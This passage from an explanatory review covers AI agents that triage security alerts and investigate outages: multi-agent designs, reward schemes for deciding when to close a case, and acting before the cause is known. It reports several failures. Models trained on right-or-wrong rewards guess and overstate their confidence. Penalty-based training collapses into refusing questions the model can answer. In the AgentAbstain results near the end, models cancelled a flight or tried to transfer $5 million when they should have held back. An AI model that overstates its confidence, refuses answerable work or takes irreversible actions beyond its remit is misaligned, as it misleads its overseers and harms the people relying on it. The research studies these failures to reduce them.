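AIDA also investigated more before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, averaging 4.8 tool calls against 2.3 and 2.8 searches that returned records against 1.9. It had at least some records before every decision on an attack alert. Empty searches were still linked to missed attacks. Only ten attack investigations had one, and those ten included four of AIDA's seven missed attacks.

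AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about $0.11 per alert, compared with about $0.016 for Direct-Prompt, the cheapest approach. A company with 3,000 alerts a day would pay about $330 a day instead of $50. Chain-of-Verification cost nearly as much as AIDA and performed far worse, so the extra computation alone does not explain the improvement.

### Where the improvement came from

The published results suggest that the challenger and the judge did not reduce missed attacks. The judge overruled the investigator on 31 alerts, each time correctly dismissing a harmless alert that the investigator wanted to escalate. The investigator's own proposals therefore missed the same seven attacks as the full system. In the main test, which used GPT-4.1, every case ended in the first round, so the judge never asked for more evidence.

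Tsegai and colleagues tested the effect of removing each agent in turn on a smaller set of 300 alerts, 54 of them attack-related. The error counts can be calculated from the percentages they report.

| Agents in use | Attacks missed | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator only | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Investigator and challenger | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Investigator and judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
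| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The investigator alone scored 0.917, well above the 0.744 that the best simpler approach scored on the larger set. Adding the other two agents removed four false alarms but did not reduce missed attacks, and it used more than five times as many tokens. Only the judge had a statistically clear effect. Without it, the challenger made the final decision and escalated too often, as Self-Refine had done.

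The challenger's contribution is uncertain. With the earlier example costs of 100 units for a missed attack and 2 for a review, the full system's errors would cost 402 units, compared with 208 for the version without a challenger. The gap comes from two attack alerts and could easily be chance, but a team should still test the cheaper version before paying for the full one.

#### Instructions that suit the benchmark

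AIDA's instructions may account for much of the improvement. They tell the investigator that for scanning and other single-step events, the alert's own content is often the only sign of an attack, so finding no related activity does not make the alert harmless. They also tell it to lean towards escalation if the alert shows traces of an attacker's tool, even when it finds nothing else. Nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from website scans, so this advice addresses almost exactly the cases that the simpler approaches missed.

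The advice is sound, and a human analyst might give it to a new colleague, but it makes the comparison hard to interpret. Tsegai's team adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days of recordings. Separating the effect of the advice from that of the design would require giving Direct-Prompt the same advice, and the reported ablations do not include that test.

The instructions might also work less well when an attacker uses a stolen password. They let the judge dismiss an alert if its content shows no attacker's tool, scanning or abnormal behaviour. An ordinary command run from an administrator's account could meet that description, unless the judge treats the unusual hour as abnormal. In the main test, AIDA missed one of the two alerts about an intruder gaining administrator rights.

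A second set of recordings provides some reassurance. With unchanged instructions, AIDA scored 0.927 on 337 alerts from a campaign that also included password cracking and data theft. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms. In the missed case, the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once in a larger scan, so it found only the original alert. The challenger and the judge had the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the dismissal. Both sets of recordings belong to the same family of datasets, so a test on a real company's alerts would be more informative.

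How well the design works also depends on the model. On the 300-alert set, the small model Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1's score of 0.952, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.098. Extra rounds helped GPT-OSS 120B, which corrected seven wrong verdicts and changed no correct ones to wrong. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18 verdicts in the extra rounds but changed 33 correct ones to wrong.

### Several analysts working separately

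AIDA's challenger sees a verdict before it forms a view. Another way to keep rival explanations open is to have several agents investigate before any of them has seen another's conclusion. The system for driverless mining trucks built by Seegers and colleagues does this. An initial step rewrites the fault report as a neutral description of the symptoms and produces a timeline from the truck's recordings. Four analysts, all using the same model, then work in separate sessions:

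- One builds a fault tree, which starts from the symptom and branches into the conditions that could have produced it.
- One looks for less obvious causes, for example by comparing where the problem occurred with where it could have occurred but did not.
- One traces the observed behaviour through the program code.
- One checks whether a recent change to the code introduced the fault.

If the person who reported the fault suggested a cause, a fifth analyst tests that theory, and the others never see it. Every analyst must list evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none. The system then merges matching explanations and ranks them, partly by how many analysts reached each one.

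The system named a faulty file among its top three explanations in 10 of 12 past incidents, compared with 8 for a single agent with the same model and tools. The median cost per incident was $8.69 for the system and $0.94 for the single agent. The researchers accept that a difference of two cases could come from variation between runs. A fairer comparison might give the single agent a similar budget. Finding the file did not always mean explaining the fault. Of the two experts who rated the explanations, one accepted an explanation in 9 cases and the other in 4.

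One incident shows both the benefit and the risk of this design. A truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter had noticed that the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit, and blamed the speed control. The excess speed had actually switched off the search for undrivable ground, which hid the edge. The single agent followed the reporter's theory in all three of its explanations. In the larger system, one analyst found the real fault after seeing a neutral description that mentioned the excess speed but not the reporter's theory. The system ranked this explanation third because no other analyst had found it.

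CORTEX, the alert-triage system built by Wei and colleagues, also divides the work among several agents. Its F1 score for alerts that needed action was 0.78, against 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, even though CORTEX escalates an alert when any one procedure finds grounds to, which would normally produce more false alarms. The median time per alert rose from about 45 seconds to 152. CORTEX also made more tool calls and used procedures written for each type of alert, so the gain in accuracy may not come from using several agents.

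Cloud vendors describe outage agents that investigate several hypotheses in parallel. Each hypothesis gets some attention, but an investigator testing only one may count evidence as support for it even when that evidence fits all of them. Comparing the results in a single table, as in analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), would reveal such evidence.

### When agreement counts as evidence

The ranking of the mining-truck explanations assumes that a conclusion is more credible if several analysts reach it. That depends on why they agree. Suppose an analyst blames a scheduled script 80% of the time when a script is the cause, and 30% of the time when it is not. If a script is as likely as not to be the cause at the outset, one analyst blaming it raises the probability to 73%. Three analysts blaming it raise the probability to 95% if their errors are independent.

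Suppose most of the errors have a common source. In 20% of the cases where a script is not the cause, the alert mentions an audit, which misleads every analyst. In the other 80%, each analyst wrongly blames a script 12.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each analyst is still wrong 30% of the time overall. But when all three blame a script, the probability that a script is the cause is only 72%, no better than with a single verdict, because the mention of an audit is the most likely reason for all three to be wrong.

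Voting among copies of one model did not remove shared errors in ALERT-BENCH, where a vote among three ReAct runs missed slightly more attacks than a single run. Changing the procedure made errors more varied, even with the same model. The five approaches all missed the same 26 of the 225 attack alerts and all caught the same 32. If their errors had been independent, these counts would have been about 9 and 4. Their errors were far from identical, but they overlapped, partly because some alerts were harder than others.

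People show a similar pattern. *The CACHE study* (Convertino, Billman and colleagues, 2008) found much less bias when people analysed evidence alone or in groups with differing views than in groups whose members held similar beliefs. Dhami and colleagues note that the study had only nine groups of three.

The mining-truck analysts were partly independent because they used different methods and most did not know the reporter's theory, so their agreement means more than that of three identical runs. But they shared a model and a timeline, and that timeline could omit a cause that left no anomaly in the recordings. In eight of the nine cases where an expert accepted an explanation, at least two analysts had contributed to the highest-ranked accepted one. This is weak support for ranking explanations by agreement unless we also know how often several analysts agreed on ones that the experts rejected.

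A team can measure how much weight to give agreement between its analysts by running them on past incidents with known causes. If two analysts are each wrong 20% of the time and both name the same wrong cause in 18% of incidents, the second adds almost no information, but if they do so in only 2%, their agreement is strong evidence that they are right. When only one analyst proposes an explanation, the team can look for a check that would distinguish it from the leading one. In the ramp incident, the team could check whether the terrain search was running when the truck reached the edge.

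## Training agents to decide when to close

Training changes the language model itself, unlike adding a review step or a separate judge. The model can be trained to imitate good investigations or rewarded for good decisions, but the most common reward encourages premature closure.

### How a reward encourages guessing

Rewards in training work like the test scores described earlier. If a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, the model learns to guess, while a penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice when its confidence is low. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the penalty. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the designer sets the penalty to t ÷ (1 − t), which is 1 point for a 50% threshold and 9 points for 90%. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviews grade answers only as right or wrong. *Evaluating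 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument in *Nature*.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how right-or-wrong rewards affect a model's confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that each depend on two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. The trained model answered 63% correctly. Its average squared error in confidence (0.37) equals its share of wrong answers, which suggests that it reported nearly 100% confidence every time.

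Search agents trained with rewards also answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs in the SeekBench benchmark, according to *DoGBench* (2026). That figure alone does not show how often the same agents would have done so without the training.

### Imitating audited investigations

Bi and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on Nautil, their collection of investigations that may end without a cause. In the first stage the model imitated 545 example investigations, which a larger "teacher" model, GPT-6 Sol, had produced as follows:

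1. The teacher read the case file, the official analysis and the official outcome. It then planned an investigation, choosing which evidence to request in each turn and writing a final answer.
2. A program inserted the real evidence. It rejected plans that cited evidence the teacher had not requested or that contradicted the official outcome.
3. The teacher added exact citations and a hypothesis ledger, which marked each explanation as open, favoured or weakened.
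4. The teacher scored the result from −5 to +5 on points such as use of evidence and honest closure. The researchers kept investigations that scored at least 4, and let the teacher revise those that scored 3 once.

Only 518 of 1,345 generated investigations passed the audit, and later additions and removals brought the whole collection to 731. The teacher model both wrote and graded the investigations, so the audit was not independent. Because the model also had the outcome in advance, its investigations follow the official argument and probably contain few false starts.

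The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which the model investigated cases itself and a program rewarded the results. The table shows the effect of each stage, measured on the 64 test cases from official reports. Evidence dependence was measured only on the 23 of those cases with a determined cause. GPT-6 Sol judged the last three rows.

| Measure | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
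|---|---|---|---|
| Determined cases closed | 81.2% | 44.9% | 81.2% |
| Undetermined cases left open | 18.7% | 93.5% | 85.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 49.9% | 69.2% | 83.3% |
| Balanced accuracy within sources | 48.2% | 60.4% | 74.1% |
| Evidence dependence | 5.8 points | 26.1 points | 15.9 points |
| Answers that overstate the evidence | 97% | 35% | 38% |
| Answers that name the right cause | 54% | 56% | 62% |
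| Right cause without overstatement | 3% | 43% | 36% |

Imitation made the model more careful but not much better at finding causes. In the take-off accident, it now left the case open and explained that the unsupervised compression test did not establish an engine failure. Its decisions to close also depended more on the evidence. In the airbag case, it blamed faulty connectors only when the file contained the grounds for that conclusion. Otherwise, it treated the warranty claims as a sign of a possible fault and left the case open.

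Overstatement fell partly because the model made fewer claims. After imitation, 27% of its answers made no claim about the cause, up from 3% before. The model also closed fewer than half of the cases it should have closed. When it left a case open, it named specific missing evidence only 32% of the time, while the untrained model did so in all ten of its judged open cases. An analyst who received such a case would know that the agent was unsure but often wouldn't know what to check next.

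### Rewarding the decision to close

In the second stage, the model investigated each case eight times, and training made the choices in the higher-scoring runs more likely. The reward for a run was:

r = D + s

D is +1 if the decision to close the case or leave it open matches the label, and −1 if it does not or if the model never states a decision. The other term, s, is zero or negative and penalises faults that a program can detect:

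| Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The final answer cites no evidence | 0.25 |
| The answer cites evidence that the model never read or that does not exist | 0.5 |
| Each turn after the sixth | 0.1, up to a total of 1 |
| Each repeated request for the same item, after the first ten | 0.1, up to a total of 1 |
| Each malformed tool call | 0.2, up to a total of 1 |
| No stated decision | 2 |

Suppose a run correctly decides to close, takes eight turns and cites one item it never read. D is +1 and s is −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7. The program then subtracts the average s of the closing runs on that case from this run's s. Runs that left the case open are adjusted separately, using their own average. If the closing runs averaged −0.3, this run's s becomes −0.4 and its reward is 0.6. Without this adjustment, the model might learn to avoid closing because closing runs tended to be longer.

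Reinforcement learning mainly restored the model's tendency to close cases. After this training, the model closed 81.2% of determined cases, up from 44.9%, and still left most undetermined cases open. It took 4.6 turns on average, down from 5.5. However, it addressed the main alternative explanation in only 17% of its answers, down from 38%.

The model's closures also seemed to depend less on the evidence. It closed 60.9% of cases when the grounds for a conclusion were removed, compared with 26.1% after imitation alone. Some of this increase reflects a general tendency to close more cases, since it also closed more of the control versions. The drop in evidence dependence from 26.1 to 15.9 points could be chance, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −10.1 to 29.0. But a drop would make sense, because the reward depends only on whether the decision is right, and a model can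 earn it by learning which kinds of case usually have an answer.

The gain in accuracy also calls for some caution, because Bi's team chose the version of the trained model using a set of cases that included 22 of the 64 test cases. On the other 42, that version had a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, but a rule based only on a case's source scored 98.3%.

#### Equal penalties for unequal mistakes

The reward treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If p is the probability that closing is right, closing is worth 2p − 1 on average and leaving the case open is worth 1 − 2p, so the model earns more reward by closing whenever p exceeds 50%. In the earlier calculation for the night-time login, dismissal was justified only when the chance of an attack was below 2%, so the model should close only when p exceeds 98%.

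If a wrong closure costs c points and the other rewards stay the same, the threshold becomes:

p > (1 + c) ÷ (3 + c)

A threshold of 98% therefore requires a penalty of 97 points. A penalty that large can disrupt training, as experiments on refusal have found.

### Which parts of the training mattered

Bi's team repeated the training with parts removed or changed. The reinforcement learning variants all started from the model that had completed the imitation stage.

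| Training | Determined cases closed | Undetermined cases left open | Balanced accuracy | Evidence dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all examples | 44.9% | 93.5% | 69.2% | 26.1 points |
| Imitation without open cases | 94.2% | 0.0% | 47.1% | 8.7 points |
| Imitation without the ledger | 62.3% | 90.2% | 76.3% | 8.7 points |
| Imitation, half the examples | 36.2% | 93.5% | 64.9% | not reported |
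| Imitation, a tenth of the examples | 7.2% | 84.6% | 45.9% | not reported |
| Reward for the decision only | 81.2% | 85.4% | 83.3% | 15.9 points |
| Also reward judged quality on every run | 17.4% | 95.9% | 56.7% | 15.9 points |
| Also reward judged quality if the decision is right | 56.5% | 89.4% | 73.0% | 20.3 points |

The examples of open cases made the largest difference. Without them, the model never left a case open and overstated the evidence in 84% of its answers. A security team that trains an agent on its resolved tickets could see the same problem, because those tickets include no open cases.

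Without the ledger, the model's closures depended much less on the evidence, although its balanced accuracy was slightly higher, by an amount that could be chance. A team that looked only at accuracy might have dropped the ledger. On the larger set of 62 cases that includes server incidents, evidence dependence was 16.7 points with the ledger and 6.5 without it. Just telling the untrained model to keep a ledger did not have the same effect, since that model still overstated the evidence in 95% of its answers.

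The model almost stopped closing cases when another language model scored the quality of the answer on every run and training added that score to the reward. The reason to score quality is that a right decision can come with a badly argued conclusion. Bi and colleagues suggest that the problem arises when all eight runs wrongly leave a case open. The runs then have the same D, so D gives the model nothing to learn from. The quality score still ranks them, and training reinforces the best-written wrong answer, including the decision to leave the case open.

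An earlier version of the reward also included a score for how well the model updated its hypotheses, but the judge rewarded the model for not updating them. This could have taught the model to anchor on its first explanation.

### Pairs that differ in one piece of evidence

The evidence-removal test on Nautil compares two versions of a case. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) used similar pairs for training, in simulated conversations where a doctor questions a patient. A separate small model, based on Qwen2.5-3B, read the conversation after each answer and decided whether to stop and make a diagnosis.

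To build each pair of examples, the researchers found a question and answer that raised another model's chance of diagnosing the patient correctly by at least 50 percentage points. The conversation through that answer became an example of when to stop. To make an example of when to continue, they replaced the last question and answer with a less useful exchange, so that the chance fell below 30%. GPT-4o wrote a reason for each decision, and the small model learned to reproduce both the reason and the decision.

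The two conversations in a pair are equally long, so the model cannot use length to tell them apart. This mattered because a model that imitated ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation went on, regardless of what the patient had said. A model trained on pairs tended to stop just after the answer that made a diagnosis possible. It also led to more correct diagnoses than a rule that stopped after the same average number of questions, though the advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which the training had not covered.

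The evidence for the written reasons is mixed. The researchers tested whether models could tell when to stop on 102 conversations built in the same way. The untrained model was right 56.7% of the time, the model trained on pairs without reasons 84.9%, and the model trained with reasons 66.3%. However, a simple classifier using the models' internal states did best on the version trained with reasons (77.4% against 64.5%), in a test of only about 30 conversations. The reasons also made the model's stopping behaviour less abrupt.

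For the night-time login, one version of a pair might end with the server's complete job list, which shows an approved audit script scheduled for 2:40. The other might end with an equally long list of software updates. An agent trained on many such pairs would have to learn to decide whether to close based on the job list rather than the number of searches.

CaRT uses a weaker standard for "enough evidence" than a triage agent needs. It counts a conversation as sufficient when another model will probably name the right diagnosis, which a model can do by guessing the most common disease. In a SOC where nearly every alert is harmless, a model could correctly guess "harmless" before searching for any evidence. A security team would therefore need analysts to mark when the evidence was sufficient, rather than relying on whether a model's verdict was correct.

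### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani's team kept the reward for a right answer but also had the model report its confidence. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is:

reward = y − (q − y)²

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. The model still gains by attempting every question, but not by overstating its confidence.

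If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model reports q = p. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model also gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

On the questions with missing paragraphs, this reward left accuracy almost unchanged, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% for right-or-wrong rewards. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, called calibration error, fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, much lower than the 0.46 for right-or-wrong rewards but still large.

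This method lets the team choose the threshold after training. The team could dismiss alerts about a spare test machine at 80% confidence and alerts about the company's main servers only at 98%. But a 98% threshold is useful only if the model's confidence is accurate to within a point or two at that level. An average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is far too large, and even with an average error of 0.03, the most confident answers could be off by more. The team would have to check how accurate its agent's confidence is on its own alerts, especially above the threshold.

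### When training collapses into refusal

A more direct way to discourage guessing is to give +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this scoring can teach a model to abstain even on questions it can answer.

Suppose the penalty is 4.5, so a model should answer only when it is more than 82% sure. Half of the questions are easy, and the model gets 90% of them right. The rest are hard, and it gets 20% right. Answering an easy question is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 4.5 = 0.45 on average, and answering a hard one is worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 4.5 = −3.4, so the ideal policy is to answer only the easy questions. But a model that starts by answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question, and the quickest improvement is to answer less often overall. If the same parameters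 control that decision for both kinds of question, the model starts refusing the easy ones too.

A model that has almost stopped answering may be unable to recover. If it answers with probability a, the training signal for the decision to answer is proportional to a × (1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is one half but only about 0.001 when a is one in a thousand. Training often includes a second term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that the same factor weakens this term too. The average reward still rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

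The researchers confirmed this with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 500 questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A single run with a 7B model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

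Changing the penalty may not produce the intended threshold either. Many training methods, including the one used on Nautil, compare several runs on the same question and rescale their rewards. Once answers become rare, each group of runs contains at most one answer among many refusals. After rescaling, that answer has the same influence whether the penalty was 1 or 9, so the model learns a threshold of 50% regardless of the penalty.

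Search agents can collapse into abstaining almost every time, even when wrong answers carry no penalty. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. An ideal agent would abstain only when it was less than 5% sure, but an agent trained with these rewards from the start abstained 99.9% of the time. Abstaining takes one step, while finding an answer takes several successful searches that the agent has not yet learned to make. Agents that had first imitated 5,000 good searches did not collapse. With a reward of 0.20 for abstaining, they abstained on 23.9% of questions.

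Zhang and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. They set it higher for questions that an earlier version of the agent had usually got wrong, and lowered it if the agent abstained too often. For agents first trained by imitation, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 55.9% to 66.2%, while the share of all questions answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

Nautil's simple reward may have avoided collapse for similar reasons. The model had already learned by imitation how to investigate. Training also drew equally from closable and open cases, so closing everything and closing nothing both earned an average D of zero. A penalty of 97 for a wrong closure would recreate one of the conditions for collapse, because closing everything would lose an average of 48 points per case while closing nothing would still average zero.

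Che and colleagues recommend a method close to that of Damani's team. The model always answers and reports its confidence during training, and the operator applies a confidence threshold only after deployment. They also recommend giving correctness more weight in the reward than the confidence term. With equal weights, the average reward is p², where p is the chance of a right answer. This barely changes when p is close to zero, so training does little to improve the model on the hardest questions. With double weight on correctness, the 7B model answered 98% of questions, with 94% accuracy. The researchers read its confidence from its internal state, so they did not test whether it could state that confidence in words.

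Other researchers limit one kind of error instead of assigning it a penalty. *REFINE* (2026) aims for the highest accuracy an agent can reach without missing any real threat, and adjusts the agent's written instructions instead of training the model. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) caps the share of harmless alerts that an agent may escalate. Its reinforcement learning policy escalated none of them, compared with 0.7% and 4.1% for two anomaly detectors. An agent that dismissed every alert would also escalate none, so a team using such a cap must also check the false-negative rate.

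### Transfer to new kinds of incident

Training on one kind of investigation may not teach an agent when to close another. Bi's team tested its models on 141 cases from fields outside the training data, including pipeline accidents, medical cases, a simulated chemical plant and faults in microservices. Balanced accuracy was 50.6% for the untrained model, 61.7% after imitation learning and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. But within each field, most cases had the same correct decision, and no model was clearly better than chance.

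The microservice results are the most relevant to outages. All 18 cases had a known fault and enough evidence to close. The untrained model closed 94.4% of them, the model trained by imitation closed none, and the model trained with reinforcement learning closed 7.4%. An agent that behaved like the reinforcement learning model would rarely close an outage prematurely, but it would also rarely give the team a cause.

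Learning to abstain on single questions also transferred poorly. Abstain-R1, a 3B model trained to decline unanswerable questions, had a balanced accuracy of 27.9% on Nautil, and 44% of its runs ended without a decision. Its base model did badly too, so both may have been too small for long investigations.

Transfer within one type of attack looks more promising. Zloof, Shuster and colleagues (2026), in *I2C-GRPO*, trained a 4B model to triage alerts about attacks that flood a service with traffic. At each step, several larger models suggested what to check next, and others ranked the findings that those checks might produce. The small model received a higher reward for proposing checks aimed at the most important findings. On recordings from a different network, it wrongly flagged 4.9% of harmless cases, compared with 16.4% for GPT-5-mini. The training never directly rewarded stopping at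 the right time, so any improvement in closure would be a side effect.

Reliable labels are also lacking. Nautil's 545 training examples included 239 server incidents, whose labels the teacher could not reproduce. A security team's own records would have a similar problem. Usually nobody reviews a dismissed alert, so the records will list some real attacks as harmless, and an agent trained on them will learn the same mistakes.

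Such errors can also make an agent close too readily. Suppose the records wrongly label as closable 20% of the alerts that should have stayed open. If closing an alert is right with probability p, the alert will be labelled closable with probability p + 0.2 × (1 − p). Under Nautil's reward, the agent learns to close when that probability exceeds 50%, so it will close alerts once p exceeds just 37.5%. Before training, the team could have analysts re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts to estimate how many labels are wrong.

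## Acting and escalating while the cause is unknown

An agent that leaves a case open still has to decide what to do in the meantime. Triage often treats finding the cause and choosing a response as one decision, but the response usually can't wait until the cause is known. In the night-time login example, suspending the administrator's account would stop a thief and only delay an audit script, so the agent can justify it without knowing which one logged in. If the agent had to name a cause before acting, it would either name one too early or leave a possible intruder with access while it investigated.

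Engineers who keep large websites running already treat responding to an outage and finding its cause as separate decisions. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in the first edition of Google's book on site reliability engineering (SRE), advises engineers facing a major outage to resist the instinct to look for the root cause first. They should get the system working as well as they can, just as a pilot in an emergency flies the plane before diagnosing the fault. Security teams face a harder choice, because stopping an attack can also stop them from learning more about it. The US standards agency NIST, in its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), advises them to weigh quick recovery against observing the attacker or investigating more thoroughly.

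### Measures that work under several explanations

*Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) recommends preparing actions that reduce the harm from many kinds of outage and that a team can take before it fully understands the current one. Examples are returning to the previous release, moving traffic away from a broken copy of a service, and blocking a user whose requests cause crashes. For attacks, NIST suggests considering automatic containment, such as moving an infected computer to an isolated network, while also letting staff choose measures themselves.

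The table ranks some common measures from least to most risky for a typical company. The order is a judgement, and a team should make its own.

| Measure | Helps against | Harm if mistaken | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one login session | A hijacked session | The user has to log in again | Immediate |
| Suspend one account | A stolen password or a runaway script | The owner and any scheduled jobs stop working | Minutes |
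| Move traffic off one copy of a program | Bad hardware or a local software fault | The other copies carry more load | Minutes |
| Isolate one employee's computer | Malware or an intruder | One person cannot work | Minutes |
| Roll back a release | Most faults that the release introduced | Recent fixes disappear | Install it again, if the stored data still fits |
| Isolate a critical server | An intruder or spreading malware | Part of the business stops | Quick, but lost business stays lost |
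| Wipe and rebuild a machine | Malware or damaged software | Evidence and unsaved data disappear | Impossible for anything not copied |

The earlier threshold formula, 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), also applies to these measures. If suspending the account prevents 30 units of damage in an attack and causes 1 unit otherwise, the agent should suspend it whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 30/1), or 3.2%. If isolating the whole file server prevents 60 units in an attack and causes 40 otherwise, the threshold is 40%. If the chance of an attack is 10% before any search, the agent should suspend the account at once, leave the server connected and investigate.

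Security staff make a similar distinction. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One analyst thought delay was riskier than a mistaken response and said of a wrongly locked account that "the admin can unlock it the next day". A manager warned that wrongly isolating a critical server would disrupt the business.

The risk of an action also changes with circumstances. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues), which describes Google's agents for outage work, notes that moving traffic out of one location may be safe on an ordinary day but dangerous at peak load. Some diagnosis is still necessary. In an example from Mace, a new release causes errors on one server, so a team moves traffic away from that server, but half an hour later the next server installs the same release.

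### Preserving evidence before a rollback

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example releases new payment software at 14:00. At 14:06 the payment page starts timing out, and requests to the database triple. The cause could be the release or a failing disk that makes the software repeat its requests.

At 14:08 an agent rolls back the release. This restarts every copy of the payment program, which clears the backlog of repeated requests, and the page recovers. It could have recovered, at least for a while, whether the release or the failing disk was the cause. But the restart also erases the programs' memory and the logs stored with them, and the waiting requests are gone from the database. The team blames the release, so the failing disk stays in service.

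The agent could have preserved the evidence first:

1. It saves the database's list of running and waiting requests, together with its disk measurements, because these change from second to second.
2. It stops sending customers to one copy of the new program but leaves that copy running, so that its memory and settings survive.
3. It copies the logs of the other copies to separate storage.
4. It records the software version, the settings and the time of each action.
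5. It rolls back the other copies after two minutes at most, even if the copying is unfinished.

Once the database is healthy, an engineer can send test payments to the copy the agent kept. If the copy makes nine requests per payment where the old version makes three, the release caused the flood. If it also makes three, the extra requests were probably repeats, and the engineer should examine the disk.

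If 100 payments fail each minute, taking two minutes to preserve the evidence means 200 more failed payments. A second outage of 30 minutes would mean 3,000. The delay is therefore worthwhile if the evidence lowers the chance of a second outage by more than about 7 percentage points (200 ÷ 3,000).

Two minutes may be too long if the fault is destroying data. Google recommends preserving logs during triage, but also suggests freezing a system that may be corrupting data beyond recovery. A rollback can also do damage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when AI tools produce code quickly, dozens of other changes may have followed the last good version, and a rollback can remove security patches along with the fault. They recommend switching off the faulty feature through a setting where possible, which can also leave the program and its memory in place.

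The same conflict arises during an attack. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warns that repairing affected systems before protecting their data can destroy the contents of memory, TechTarget reports. Early repairs can also alert attackers, who may change their methods and stay in the network. Disconnecting a computer but leaving it switched on preserves its memory but can still alert the attackers.

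Some organisations let an attacker continue inside a monitored decoy system to gather evidence. NIST warns that delaying containment this way can be dangerous because the attacker may reach other systems, and advises consulting lawyers first. An agent should not make that choice alone. NIST also wants teams to record what they do during an investigation and protect the record from alteration, so an agent's log should be stored where the agent cannot edit it.

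### Budgets, provisional verdicts and deadlines

A temporary measure gives an agent more time to investigate, but the investigation still needs a limit, which the surrounding software should enforce, as in the experiments with failing search tools. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's system for adding context to alerts gives its agents about two minutes because any delay in mitigation is harmful. The agents query many sources at once and attach their findings to the alert with links to the data. They cannot change the running systems.

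For the night-time login, a complete rule might have four parts:

- **Budget.** The agent gets five minutes or eight searches, whichever runs out first. Failed searches count, or the agent could retry a broken tool until the time is up.
- **Provisional verdict.** When the budget runs out, the agent must state which explanations remain, how likely each one is and what evidence is missing.
- **Default action.** If the evidence does not justify dismissal, the software keeps the account suspended and calls the analyst on duty.
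- **Reopening conditions.** If an analyst later closes the case, it reopens when the account logs in from a new address, when missing logs arrive or when the administrator denies having scheduled a script.

The record must distinguish a provisional verdict from a final one. Otherwise the next analyst may treat the case as closed, and a future agent may learn from it as if somebody had confirmed the cause. The reopening conditions also have to be specific enough for a program to check, because a vague note such as "keep monitoring" would not trigger a reopening.

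If the software dismisses unresolved alerts by default at the deadline, an intruder can benefit by setting off thousands of other alerts to slow the agent down. If it escalates them by default, a broken log database can flood the analysts with alerts. A company with 10,000 alerts a day receives about 417 an hour, and nearly all of those might reach the deadline during a one-hour failure. The software should combine them into one case about the broken database and keep the individual alerts for later investigation.

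Temporary measures need deadlines too. NIST distinguishes emergency workarounds that a team must remove within hours, temporary ones that it will remove within two weeks, and permanent solutions. When a deadline arrives, the team should decide whether to lift the measure rather than let it lapse automatically, because a locked account that reopened on schedule would let a thief back in.

Google's outage agent, AI Operator, waits for a set period after each repair. If the alert clears, the agent finishes; otherwise it starts a new investigation. It immediately passes the incident to an engineer if it cannot find a cause or the case falls outside its limits. Finishing when the alert clears makes sense for restoring service, but in the payment outage it could have left the failing disk undiscovered. A team can avoid this by recording "service restored" and "cause found" separately and keeping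 the incident open until both are true.

### Whether agents know when not to act

An agent that can suspend accounts or roll back releases also needs to know when not to do so. AgentAbstain, the test with pairs of nearly identical tasks, suggests that many agents lack this judgment. Liu and colleagues found that the 17 models, on average, acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action but held back correctly in only 59.1% of those that did not.

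About half of the task pairs involved changing something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and the rest only required a report. Models were no more likely to hold back correctly on tasks that involved a change (58.5%) than on report-only tasks (61.8%). In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them.

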